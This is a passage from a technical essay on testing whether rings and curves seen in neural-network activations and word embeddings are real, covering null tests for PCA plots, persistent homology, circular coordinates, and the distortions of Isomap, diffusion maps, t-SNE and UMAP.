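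Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often.

The theorem assumes translation symmetry, which means that the ratio of Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ depends only on the distance between the two words' positions on a scale such as the calendar. The entries of M then also depend only on that distance. If the words are evenly spaced on a cycle and the embedding has enough dimensions, every principal component is a sine or cosine of position. In Wikipedia, the entries for months and years fall off roughly exponentially with distance. For months, the height of the wave with n cycles per year is therefore proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where a larger σ means that similarity fades more slowly.

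A companion result predicts that a line with ends, such as historical years, forms an open curve made of waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers. Two components show the arch, and further components add ripples like those in a language model's character-count curve. These shapes appear in embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The theory predicted the waves' relative heights well, but usually not their absolute heights.

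The months still formed a circle in calendar order after the team removed the data on how often they occur together. The abstract describes a test that removes all sentences mentioning two months, but the team edited the table instead of the text. They set Mᵢⱼ to zero for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only by chance. The embeddings had 1,000 dimensions and covered a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The team left "May" out when computing the components because the word has another meaning. The inner products came close to the values that the edit had erased.

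The missing information came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. The months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle, but the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The team also proved why the edit has so little effect. If N words depend on the time of year, the table's leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, while the edit changes at most 144 entries, so the leading eigenvectors barely move when N is large. The limited number of dimensions is essential, because in this theory an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros.

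The circle is therefore a real and robust property of the vectors, and it reflects the seasons. But word embeddings contain it without being trained to answer questions about months, so finding the same circle in a language model is not evidence that the model uses it to calculate.

### Whether a network uses its ring

A circle would suit such calculations because adding months amounts to turning it. Some small networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, rely on a circle. Kitouni and colleagues describe one that averages the vectors of the two numbers and chooses its answer by which slice of the plane the average falls in. Feeding points from all over the plane back into the network reveals these slices.

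Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works differently. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They established this by patching, or copying part of an activation from one prompt into another. Patching from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt made the model answer 14, and patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made it answer February. When patching from month questions into addition prompts, more than 60 per cent of patches gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and none gave a month.

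The addition takes place around layer 18, at the last position in the prompt. The team searched the top five principal components there and found no reliable circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although the circle for the month named in the question was present at that word's position. The search alone would be weak evidence, since a circle could lie outside those five components, but the patching results don't depend on the search. The model does represent the sum with circular features, whose periods include 2, 5 and 10 but not 12. These findings are compatible with Wurgaft and colleagues' steering of the same model, because moving an activation along the curve of answers can change the answer without revealing how the model reached it.

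In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent network to navigate mazes of 10 by 10 squares with a view of only 3 by 3. Such a network carries a hidden state from one step to the next. PCA of the hidden states showed rings on which neighbouring points often corresponded to similar directions of travel. Li and Liu warn that rings in a PCA plot do not confirm that the full space matches spatial features, and that other structure may remain hidden.

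The way they collected the states is another reason for caution. They fed the network repeating observations, or sent it back and forth through a maze, until its activity settled into a cycle. Activity that repeats must trace a closed path, whatever it represents. They also turned the routes into small images, and PCA of these images gave a similar ring. This resemblance is weak evidence too, because direction is cyclic and any data that vary smoothly with it tend to form a ring. Their intervention is more informative. They disturbed the patterns of neural activity that correlated best with the routes, which doubled the length of the agent's paths and halved its success rate. The agent evidently needs those patterns, though the test does not show that it needs the ring.

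### Null tests for a curve

A null test compares the picture with what PCA produces when the claimed structure is absent. The simplest version shuffles the labels but leaves the points in place, to test whether the order along the curve matches the concept. Twelve months can be arranged around a ring in 19,958,400 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so exact calendar order is very unlikely to arise by chance. But shuffling also destroys any smooth change from one label to the next, so a random walk labelled by time would easily pass the test. Passing is therefore not evidence of a loop or of a second variable.

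A matched random walk is a better control for the shape. It should have the same number of points, step lengths and dimensions as the data, along with any drift, momentum or pull towards a centre. If PCA gives the walk the same arch and similar variance shares, the arch needs no further explanation. For a ring, it also helps to measure the gap between the ends in the full space. A random walk through 12 points typically ends about 3.3 step lengths from its start, whereas in an evenly spaced ring of months the last month is one step from the first. If the data come from a repeating process, as in the maze experiment, they should be compared with a random walk that must return to its starting point, because such a walk also gives a ring.

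Plotting each component separately against the order of the items also helps. The table shows what smoothness alone produces for a long random walk and for the 12 months with similarity e^(−d/3).

| Component | Random walk: oscillations from start to end | Share of variance | Months: oscillations per year | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 61% | 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% | 1 | 30% |
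| 3 | 1½ | 7% | 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 2 | 8% |

The exact shares depend on how quickly similarity fades. If the higher components are harmonics (waves at multiples of the slowest frequency), they all describe the same variable, and it would be a mistake to count them as separate discoveries. Departures from the pattern are more interesting. In Karkada and colleagues' embeddings of historical years, the curve follows the predicted waves except for kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they no longer fit the pattern of other years.

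## How persistent homology counts holes without a projection

Persistent homology counts holes using the distances between activations in the full space. It involves no projection, so a fold in a PCA plot can't affect the count. The null tests above, by contrast, start from a PCA plot, which may already have merged points or closed a hole.

### From distances to bars

Persistent homology starts from the distances between every pair of activations, computed from all their coordinates. At a chosen scale r, an edge joins any two points that are at most r apart. Three points that are all joined to each other form a filled triangle, four form a solid tetrahedron, and larger groups form the equivalent in higher dimensions. These pieces are called simplices, and together they make up the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale r. The complex only lists which groups of points lie close together, so it works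 the same way in 3,072 dimensions as in two.

The scale then rises from zero, where every point is a separate piece. As edges appear, pieces merge and chains of edges close into loops, and later triangles fill those loops. Every piece, loop or void has a birth, the scale at which it appears, and a death, the scale at which it merges with another or fills in. Its bar is the interval between the two. One piece always survives, so its bar never ends. A persistence diagram plots each bar as a point, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical, so long bars lie far above the diagonal.

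Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, use this convention for the scale. Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, instead put a ball of radius r around each point and join two points when their balls touch, which halves every birth and death value.

Counting loops takes some care, because not every closed chain of edges surrounds a hole. The three edges of a filled triangle form a closed chain, but there is nothing missing inside it. Two filled triangles that share an edge have a four-sided outline, and that outline surrounds no hole either. A closed chain therefore counts as a loop only if it is not the outline of any set of filled triangles. Two closed chains count as the same loop if filled triangles exactly cover the region between them. This gives

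b1 = (edges − points + pieces) − (independent triangle outlines).

The first bracket is the number of independent closed chains, and the second removes those that triangles fill. Take the four corners of a square with sides of length 1. At scale 1 there are four edges and no triangles, so b1 = 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. At scale 1.414 the diagonals also become edges, which makes six edges and three independent closed chains. There are now four filled triangles, and together they fill all three chains, so b1 = 0. For larger clouds, software does this calculation with a large matrix and a procedure similar to solving simultaneous equations. It usually works modulo 2 or another prime, and the choice matters only for unusual shapes.

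### Twelve points on a circle

If the months lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between two months k steps apart is 2 sin(15° × k), so new edges appear at only six scales.

| Scale | Months that join | Edges | Triangles | (b0, b1, b2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.518 | none | 0 | 0 | (12, 0, 0) |
| 0.518 | 1 step apart | 12 | 0 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1 | 2 steps apart | 24 | 12 | (1, 1, 0) |
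| 1.414 | 3 steps apart | 36 | 36 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1.732 | 4 steps apart | 48 | 76 | (1, 0, 3) |
| 1.932 | 5 steps apart | 60 | 160 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 6 steps apart | 66 | 220 | (1, 0, 0) |

The loop is born at 0.518, when the last gap between neighbours closes. The first triangles are narrow and only thicken the ring into a band. At 1.732, January, May and September form a triangle that covers the centre. Its outline goes once round the circle, so the loop dies. Adamaszek and Adams (2015), in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, prove in general that a circle's loop lasts until edges span a third of the way round.

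A circle has no voids, but three appear at 1.732. Four large triangles now span the same ring, and each neighbouring pair encloses a space, like the skins of a drum. Adamaszek and Adams show that a full circle also produces holes of dimension 3, 5, 7 and so on as the scale grows. *Homotopy distributions for Vietoris-Rips complexes of random circle samples* (2026) gives the exact probability of each possible shape when the points are placed on the circle at random. So a short void bar that starts where a long loop bar ends is not evidence of a sphere.

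Suppose instead that all 12 points are the same distance apart. This takes 11 dimensions, and a network would produce it by giving each month its own direction at right angles to the rest. If the distance is 1.414, all 66 edges and all 220 triangles appear together at that value, so no loop ever exists. Yet the same points form a perfect ring in calendar order when projected onto one particular plane. That plane holds only 18 per cent of the variance, but so does every other plane, so its explained variance is no reason to distrust it.

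Twelve tight clusters arranged in a ring give almost the same bar as a continuous circle sampled at 12 points, so a long bar does not show whether anything lies between the months. Persistent homology therefore could not have replaced the test that Gupta and colleagues ran on the arcs of the weekday ring.

The scale at which a bar starts can matter as much as the number of bars. The figure-eight curve from the PCA examples has one loop in three dimensions, but two of its strands pass within 1 unit of each other. With dense sampling, one loop bar starts near zero and a second starts at scale 1, when an edge joins the strands. In the PCA plane the strands cross, so both bars start near zero. Someone who only counted the long bars would find two in both cases and miss the crossing that the projection introduced.

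### Noise, gaps and stability

Irregular spacing shortens a bar mainly by delaying its birth, because the loop can't close until the scale reaches the widest gap. If June is missing from the 12 months, the gap from May to July is 1 and the bar runs from 1 to 1.732, which is 60 per cent of its former length. If three months in a row are missing, the gap is 1.732. The loop then closes at the same scale at which a triangle fills it, so there is no bar.

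The essay *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* gives an example with 20 irregularly spaced points from a unit circle. Their loop is born at scale 0.85 and dies at 1.79. With even spacing, it would be born at 0.31 and die at 1.78, so the irregularity nearly tripled the birth scale but barely changed the death scale.

A stability theorem limits how far noise can move the bars. Chazal and colleagues prove it for finite clouds and for continuous shapes:

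d_b(X, Y) ≤ 2 d_GH(X, Y).

The left side is the bottleneck distance, the largest shift needed to match the bars of X with those of Y. A bar with no partner counts as a shift of half its length. The right side, 2 d_GH, is the largest difference between corresponding distances in X and Y under the best possible pairing of their points, where every point has at least one partner.

If no pairwise distance differs by more than δ between the two clouds, then any group of points that forms a simplex at scale r in one cloud forms one by scale r + δ in the other. Each cloud's complex at scale r is therefore contained in the other's at scale r + δ, which proves that no birth or death can move by more than δ.

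If every point moves by at most ε, distances change by at most 2ε, and so do the ends of matched bars. For the 12 months and ε = 0.1, the loop must be born by 0.718 and can't die before 1.532. Its bar is therefore at least 0.81 long, while the noise can't create a new bar longer than 0.4. By the same argument, if every point of a manifold lies within ε of a sample point and every sample point lies within ε of the manifold, the ends of matched bars for the manifold and the sample differ by at most 2ε.

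The theorem gives little protection against a single outlier because it depends on the largest change, not the average. For example, a thirteenth point at the centre of the circle lies 1 unit from every month. At scale 1 it forms a triangle with each neighbouring pair, so the loop dies there instead of at 1.732, and its bar is 60 per cent shorter. With real activations, nobody knows ε in advance either.

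### Judging a long bar

The usual rule is to trust long bars and ignore short ones. A bar's length is usually its lifetime, death minus birth, but this depends on the units, so multiplying every activation by ten makes every lifetime ten times longer. Bobrowski and Skraba prefer the ratio of death to birth, which is 3.35 for the 12 months on a circle of any size. The ratio is also less misleading when a few distant outliers surround an empty region. The loop they form can have a long lifetime, but it is born late, so its ratio stays low.

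The ratio separates real holes from accidental ones better as the sample grows. Among n random points, the largest ratio of any accidental loop grows roughly as log n / log log n, while the ratio of a real hole in a d-dimensional shape grows as n^(1/d). Going from a thousand points to a million raises the largest accidental ratio by about half and the ratio of a real hole in a surface by a factor of 32.

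Bobrowski and Skraba also looked for a law that describes the accidental bars. They sampled boxes, spheres, tori and Klein bottles, mostly with 10,000 to a million points, and tested random motion, patches of photographs and a speech recording. In nearly every case, the chance that an accidental Vietoris–Rips bar has a ratio of at least π (here a variable, not the circle constant) was close to

π^(−c),

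where c is a constant estimated from the diagram itself. This formula gives a p-value for each bar. To allow for testing many bars at once, they call a bar significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of bars. They offered the law as a conjecture. *Universal topological statistics on triangulated singular spaces* (2026) has since proved a universality theorem for persistence on a broad class of spaces built from simplices.

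One of their experiments used 1,000 points from a flat ring with a strip cut out of it. The cut ring has no hole, but its points usually produce one loop with a long lifetime. For a ring with outer radius 1, the significance test always rejected this false loop once the cut was about 0.15 wide. It often accepted the loop when the cut was very narrow, because 1,000 points are too few to show whether such a ring is closed. The test can also miss real holes. In their examples of complete rings, a hole of radius 0.4 was significant but one of radius 0.2 was not.

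Even if the law holds, no single threshold works for every cloud, because c varies. In a diagram with 1,000 bars, a significant bar needs a ratio of at least 3.9 if half the accidental bars have ratios above 1.1, and at least 13.5 if half have ratios above 1.2. The law also failed for slightly disturbed grids and for points that repel each other, because both are too evenly spaced to form clusters. Twelve evenly spaced months have the same problem. More basically, they produce only one loop bar, which leaves no accidental loops from which to estimate c.

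*Confidence sets for persistence diagrams* (2013) uses the data to estimate how far, in bottleneck distance, the sample's diagram could be from the true one at a chosen confidence level. A bar more than twice as long as that distance can't be noise at that confidence level. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) explains how to obtain the estimate by subsampling, and warns that cutoffs based on the stability theorem are often conservative, so they tend to discard real holes along with the noise.

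For small clouds, simulated baselines are more practical. A researcher can shuffle each coordinate separately across the points, which keeps the spread of every coordinate but breaks the relations between them. Shuffling the labels would have no effect, because persistent homology doesn't use them. A researcher can also draw random clouds from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix as the data. PCA depends only on that matrix, so a bar that stands out from this baseline is evidence that explained variance could not have provided. If the data's longest bar is longer than every bar in 99 baseline clouds, the probability of that result under the baseline is 1 in 100.

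*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) studies how the activations of four language models change during fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. It uses a simpler Gaussian baseline, with the same number of points and dimensions as the activations but equal variance in every direction. Compared with this baseline, individual summaries of the bars were not informative, but the way 41 summaries changed together was. Equal variance is a weak baseline for activations, which usually vary far more in some directions than in others.

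### Choosing a distance

Malhotra and colleagues used Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activations, so it ignores their lengths. A graph geodesic links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures the shortest route along those links, which approximates distance along the manifold. The choice changes the bar even when the points stay the same:

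| Distance between the 12 months | Birth | Death | Death / birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.518 | 1.732 | 3.35 |
| Cosine | 0.134 | 1.5 | 11.2 |
| Graph geodesic, two neighbours each | 0.518 | 2.071 | 4 |

For activations of length one, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. The edges appear in the same order under both distances, but cosine distance squares the ratio, so a threshold chosen for one distance can't be used for another.

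*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) scales activations to length one before measuring Euclidean distances, so that their original length doesn't affect the result. This makes sense if length mainly reflects how strongly a concept is present, as Engels and colleagues found for the first component of their clouds. But scaling projects the points onto a sphere, which can merge some of them. For example, a circle of radius 1 whose centre lies 3 units from the origin, in a plane through the origin, collapses to an arc and loses its hole. Comparing the bars before and after scaling would reveal this.

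Geodesic distances suit strongly bent manifolds, but one false link in the graph between distant parts of the manifold can shorten many distances. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) recommends distances that average over many routes through the graph. These distances still worked in tests with many noisy dimensions.

### How many points and which holes

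The amount of computation depends far more on the number of points than on the number of dimensions, because the coordinates are used only to compute the initial table of distances. A thousand points have about 500,000 possible edges, 166 million triangles and 41 billion tetrahedra. Finding the deaths of loops requires triangles, and finding those of voids requires tetrahedra. Many studies of activations therefore count loops but not voids. This is enough to check a ring, but it can't distinguish a sphere from a disc, because neither has a loop.

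*Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) describes a widely used program that avoids storing most of these simplices. It recomputes parts of the matrix when it needs them and skips pairs of simplices that obviously cancel. Ripser took 0.66 seconds and 116 megabytes of memory to compute the holes, including voids, for 192 random points on a sphere, while an older program, Dionysus, took 596 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes. These savings are possible because nearly all holes die at the scale at which they are born. Of the 1,143,135 pairs of births and deaths in the calculation for voids, only one had a bar of non-zero length. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) adapts the method to graphics processors.

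Setting a maximum scale also reduces computation. Bauer processed 50,000 points on a torus in 117 seconds by leaving out all edges longer than 0.15. But a large hole may still be open at the maximum scale, so its death is unknown. Its death-to-birth ratio is then at least the maximum scale divided by its birth. Bobrowski and Skraba suggest raising the maximum only until either that lower bound becomes significant or the hole dies.

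A common way to subsample the cloud is to pick one point and then repeatedly add the point farthest from those already chosen. These landmarks cover the cloud evenly, and if every point lies within ε of a landmark, then by the stability theorem the bars move by at most 2ε. In one example, *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal Z-Bundles* (2018) uses 50 landmarks chosen this way, 5 per cent of the data. However, picking the farthest point each time tends to select outliers, which are the points most likely to distort the bars. Random subsamples avoid that bias but can leave gaps, so it helps to draw many. Malhotra and colleagues averaged over 64 subsamples for each cloud, and did not treat them as independent evidence because they overlapped.

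### From a loop to an angle

A bar shows that a loop exists but not what the loop represents. To investigate that, a researcher can use circular coordinates, which give every point an angle around the loop, and compare the angles with a label. *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2009) introduced the method. It uses cohomology, a counterpart of homology that gives the same bars but assigns numbers to edges instead of tracing chains of edges.

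The first step is to pick a long bar and a scale at which its loop is open. The software then gives every edge a whole number α, so that the numbers add up to zero around each filled triangle but not around the loop. For the 12 months at scale 0.518, the edge from December to January could get 1 and all other edges 0. One trip round the year then adds up to 1, which represents a full turn. These numbers identify the loop, but they put the whole turn on a single edge.

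The next step spreads the turn out. The software chooses a number f for each point that minimises

Σ (α_ab + f_b − f_a)²,

where the sum runs over all edges from a to b. Adding these differences of f doesn't change the total around any closed chain. For the months, the smallest sum occurs when every edge carries 1/12 of a turn. The value of f, ignoring whole turns, is then the angle: 0° for January, 30° for February and so on.

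de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson tried this on 400 noisy points around a circle. At scale 0.4 the result closely matched the known angle. At scale 0.14 they deliberately chose a short bar, and the resulting coordinate wound around a small gap in the data instead. Their other examples include a trefoil knot, which has a crossing in every flat picture. The circular coordinate still followed the knot once round from start to finish, because it never needed a flat picture. For a torus, the method found two coordinates, one for each of the known angles.

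If there is no long bar, there may be no useful angle. *Subsampling, aligning, and averaging to find circular coordinates in recurrent time series* (2024) treats a missing long bar as a sign that a circular coordinate can't adequately describe the data. If there are several long bars, the data may need several coordinates. *CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit for models of brain circuits, uses one angle for rings and two for tori.

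Plotting the recovered angle against the label shows how many times the angle goes round for each cycle of the label. This detects the doubled ring of months, which a count of holes misses. The angle would go round twice in a year if recovered from the PCA picture, but only once if recovered from the full space.

Grande and Meilă (2026), in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, automate this comparison with a method called CIRCOL. The researcher supplies candidate labels, which must be angles. CIRCOL computes how each label changes along every edge and measures how well these changes match the detected loop. On a noisy circle with true angle θ, the candidates θ, 2θ and 3θ scored close to 1, 2 and 3, and labels that varied without going round scored zero. CIRCOL picks the candidate that explains the loop with the least variation, which in this test was θ.

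Labels can also help judge doubtful bars. Grande and Meilă note that usually no rule based on the bars alone can perfectly separate real loops from noise. They prove that, in the ideal continuous case, a loop that does not exist in the underlying manifold scores zero for every valid label. But a real loop also scores zero if the right label is missing from the list, so a zero is evidence of noise only when the list is complete.

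They also tested CIRCOL on simulated shapes of the ethanol molecule, in which two groups of atoms can rotate. The method found two loops and matched each to a different rotation angle. In PCA, one loop appeared in the first two components and the other in the third and fourth, so a standard plot of the first two would have shown only one loop.

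## Nonlinear embeddings as a second picture

Persistent homology can count loops and assign angles around them, but it does not show where the points lie. Researchers who doubt a PCA plot often draw a second one with a nonlinear embedding, which can bend the data to fit it into two or three dimensions. Four common methods, Isomap, diffusion maps, t-SNE and UMAP, all start from distances between nearby points in the full space, so they can separate parts of a manifold that PCA lays on top of each other. But they also introduce errors that a linear projection can't, such as tearing a continuous surface.

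### Unrolling a sheet

The standard test case is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. *Rehabilitating Isomap* defines it by two coordinates, one along the spiral and one across the width of the sheet. For example, take the points

(s cos s, s sin s, w),

with s spread evenly from 1.5π to 4.5π and w from 0 to 30. This sheet makes one and a half turns, and unrolling it would give a rectangle 89.4 long and 30 wide.

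The variance is 75 across the width, and 50.9 and 41.3 along the two principal directions of the spiral. PCA keeps the first two, which make up 75 per cent of the total, so the plot shows the roll from the side, with three layers overlapping in the middle. Points with the same w at s = 5.74 and s = 12.02 land on the same spot there, although they are 6.28 apart in a straight line and 56 apart along the sheet. If the sheet were only 20 wide, PCA would discard the width instead. The plot would then show the spiral from its end, and each point on it would represent a whole line across the sheet.

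Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, introduced Isomap to recover the flat sheet. The method has three steps:

1. Link each point to its K nearest neighbours, or to all points within a radius ε. Each link has the straight-line distance as its length.
2. Find the graph geodesic between every pair of points, which is the length of the shortest path along the links.
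3. Apply classical scaling, a form of multidimensional scaling, to the table of path lengths.

Classical scaling converts the squared distances into inner products and plots the leading eigenvectors. This minimises

E = ‖τ(D_G) − τ(D_Y)‖,

where D_G holds the path lengths, D_Y holds the distances in the picture, and τ is the conversion to inner products. With straight-line distances in place of path lengths, the result would be an ordinary PCA plot. Isomap is therefore PCA applied to distances along the manifold.

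Isomap unrolled the sheet using 1,000 points and seven neighbours for each, and the error stopped falling at two dimensions, which is the sheet's true dimension. The team also ran Isomap on 698 images of a face, each with 4,096 pixels. Three of the resulting coordinates matched the left–right pose (correlation 0.99), the up–down pose (0.90) and the direction of the light (0.92).

Tenenbaum and colleagues proved that, with enough points, Isomap recovers any manifold that can be flattened, without stretching, into a convex region, meaning one without holes or notches. A loop doesn't meet this condition, but if the links follow the loop, path lengths depend only on positions along it, and Isomap's first two coordinates form a circle. The figure-eight curve from the PCA examples therefore appears as a plain ring as long as ε is below 1; above that, links join the curve's two closest strands.

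Isomap draws every evenly sampled loop as a circle, even a knotted one, so the roundness of such a ring is not evidence of the loop's original shape. It also places neighbouring points 41 per cent farther apart than they are along the loop, and opposite points 10 per cent closer together.

### One false link

Isomap depends on every link joining points that are close along the manifold. On the roll above, a single link between adjacent layers could replace a path of length 56 with a step of 6.28. The same shortcut would also shorten the paths between many other pairs of points.

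Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, showed this on the original 1,000-point Swiss roll. They added noise with a standard deviation of 2 per cent of the data's smallest dimension and kept ε at 5, which had worked without noise. The resulting picture had large folds and preserved neither the distances nor the topology. They argued that choosing the right ε requires knowing the manifold's shape, which is what a user of Isomap is trying to find out. If ε is too small, the graph splits into separate pieces.

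In a reply published alongside, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford showed that the same level of noise caused no trouble when ε was between 4.3 and 4.6. They also proposed a way to choose ε without knowing the shape. The user tries many values and plots both the share of points cut off from the main piece of the graph and the share of variance in the path lengths that the flat picture leaves unexplained. On the noisy roll, the unexplained share was at most 0.01 for ε from 3.5 to 4.6 but rose to 0.25 at 5. The method found workable values when the noise was below about 12 per cent of the distance between layers, or 20 per cent with 2,000 points.

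This answers the objection for a sheet, but the test works only if the correct picture is flat. Activations on a closed surface would leave a large unexplained share at every ε, even without a false link.

### Averaging over many paths

Diffusion maps are less sensitive to single links because they use all paths between two points and not only the shortest. Each pair of points gets a weight such as

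W_ij = exp(−|x_i − x_j|²/ε),

which is close to 1 for near points and close to 0 for distant ones. Dividing each row of weights by its sum gives the probabilities of a random walk that usually steps to a nearby point. The diffusion distance between two points is small if walks from both have similar chances of being at any given place after t steps. One false link makes little difference if few walks cross it.

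The coordinates are eigenvectors of the table of step probabilities, each multiplied by its eigenvalue to the power t. An equivalent description is that each coordinate f minimises

Σ W_ij (f_i − f_j)²,

subject to a fixed variance and no correlation with the earlier coordinates. Diffusion maps therefore choose the functions that change most slowly over the manifold.

Diffusion maps can produce the same arches that PCA produces from smooth data, because slow functions on a line are waves. On the Swiss roll above, the slowest function makes half an oscillation along the length of 89.4 units. The next slowest makes a full oscillation along the length, because half an oscillation across the width of 30 units changes faster. After a standard correction for uneven sampling, a two-dimensional diffusion map would therefore show the sheet as a narrow arch, and the width would appear only in the third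 coordinate. The method suits a loop better because the loop's two slowest functions are a cosine and a sine, which form a ring when plotted against each other.

### Matching neighbours

The other two methods concentrate on which points are neighbours. t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, converts distances into probabilities. From point i, each other point j gets a probability proportional to exp(−|x_i − x_j|²/2σ_i²). The width σ_i adapts to the local density so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of points gives each pair a probability p_ij. In the picture, each pair has a probability q_ij proportional to 1/(1 + |y_i − y_j|²), where y_i and y_j are the plotted positions. t-SNE moves the plotted points to minimise

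Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

If the picture separates true neighbours, p is large and q is small, so the pair adds a lot to the sum. If it puts distant points together, p is almost zero and the pair adds almost nothing. The only penalty is indirect, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for this pair leaves less for the others.

UMAP, short for uniform manifold approximation and projection, also links each point to its nearest neighbours. *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022) gives the weight of the link from i to j as

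exp(−(d(x_i, x_j) − ρ_i)/σ_i),

where ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour and σ_i again adapts to the local density. The two weights for a pair, a and b, combine into v = a + b − ab. The picture has its own weight w for each pair, which falls with the plotted distance. UMAP minimises

Σ [ v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w)) ].

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, uses stochastic gradient descent to improve the picture in many small, partly random steps.

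UMAP is more closely related to persistent homology than these formulas suggest. *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) shows that each weight v can be read as the probability that an edge appears in a union of Vietoris–Rips complexes whose scales are drawn at random, one for each point. But UMAP keeps only one number per edge, and its loss doesn't count holes, so the picture isn't guaranteed to have the right number of holes.

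### Closed surfaces do not fit in the plane

No method can draw a sphere or a torus in the plane without merging some points or breaking the surface. Every point of such a surface lies in the middle of a small disc. A continuous map that merges no points would turn that disc into a patch of the plane with the point in its interior, so the picture of the whole surface would have no edge. But the image of a closed surface is bounded and includes all its limit points, and any such picture in the plane must have an edge.

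World maps separate some neighbouring points, usually by cutting the globe along a line through the Pacific. PCA is continuous, so it can merge distinct points but not pull neighbours apart. A nonlinear embedding can give every activation its own position, but some neighbours will then land far apart. A PCA plot and a UMAP plot of a torus can therefore differ even if both methods work correctly.

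An embedding that avoids both problems can still distort distances. For example, a hemisphere can be flattened without tearing only if some parts stretch. The sphere and torus both fit in three dimensions, and neuroscientists have used three-dimensional UMAP to draw the torus formed by the activity of grid cells, neurons that help an animal keep track of its position.

### Gaps, false loops and arbitrary distances

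UMAP's weights show why the distance between two clusters in its picture means little. Suppose each cluster has 100 points and UMAP uses 15 neighbours. If the clusters are well separated, all of a point's neighbours lie in its own cluster, so the weights are the same whether the clusters are 10 or 1,000 units apart. The gap in the picture comes from the starting positions and the repulsion between unlinked points.

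The apparent size of a cluster is just as unreliable. Spreading a cluster out tenfold multiplies d, ρ and σ by ten, which leaves its weights unchanged, so UMAP may draw a tight cluster and a diffuse one at the same size. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* notes that t-SNE and UMAP are known to lose variation in density, exaggerate differences between clusters, and show paths that do not exist.

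Both methods can also break continuous data into islands. If a sheet is thinly sampled along a strip, few links cross the strip, and repulsion can push the two sides apart. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, applied UMAP to a Swiss roll, and no setting recovered the flat sheet. For some numbers of neighbours, UMAP split the roll into islands. It also scrambled the order of nearby points, especially when the roll was tight.

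A false loop can arise in a similar way, if repulsion opens a gap in the middle of a filled disc. The embedding can also cut a real loop. Neither error is visible in the picture alone, but a long loop bar in the full space would support a hole seen in the picture, or show that a picture without a hole had lost one.

The starting positions matter because the optimisation makes small changes and can stop at a poor arrangement. If two stretches of a loop start out crossed, repulsion may keep them that way. Some biologists had concluded that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, Kobak and Linderman traced the difference to the software's defaults. The t-SNE programs started from random positions, while UMAP started from Laplacian eigenmaps, a close relative of diffusion maps. Given the same kind of start,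 the two methods preserved large-scale structure equally well, and both did better with informative starts than with random ones.

The usual remedy for t-SNE is to start it from a PCA plot. This improves the picture but makes it less useful as a check on PCA, because the large-scale layout may be left over from the PCA plot. If both pictures place two clusters on the left and one on the right, this is only weak evidence that the PCA layout is right.

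### The elephant dispute

Biologists have tested these methods most thoroughly on single-cell data, in which each point lists the activity of thousands of genes in one cell. Chari and Pachter reduced such data to two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, usually after PCA, and compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the picture with its 30 nearest in the full space. The average mismatch was above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. PCA with 50 dimensions also lost many neighbours, so the reduction to two dimensions did not cause all of the loss.

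The pictures also distorted larger-scale relationships. Rankings of the cell types by distance from one another had a correlation of at most 0.4 between the picture and the full space. For groups of cells that were all about the same distance apart in the full space, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within the group was 4 to 200 times as large in the pictures as in the full space.

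Chari and Pachter then built Picasso, a program that forces data into any chosen outline, including an elephant. On two measures of how well the picture preserved distances between and within cell types, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. They concluded that such pictures are counterproductive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve, and a flat PCA plot did best on them. Lause and colleagues added measures of neighbourhoods:

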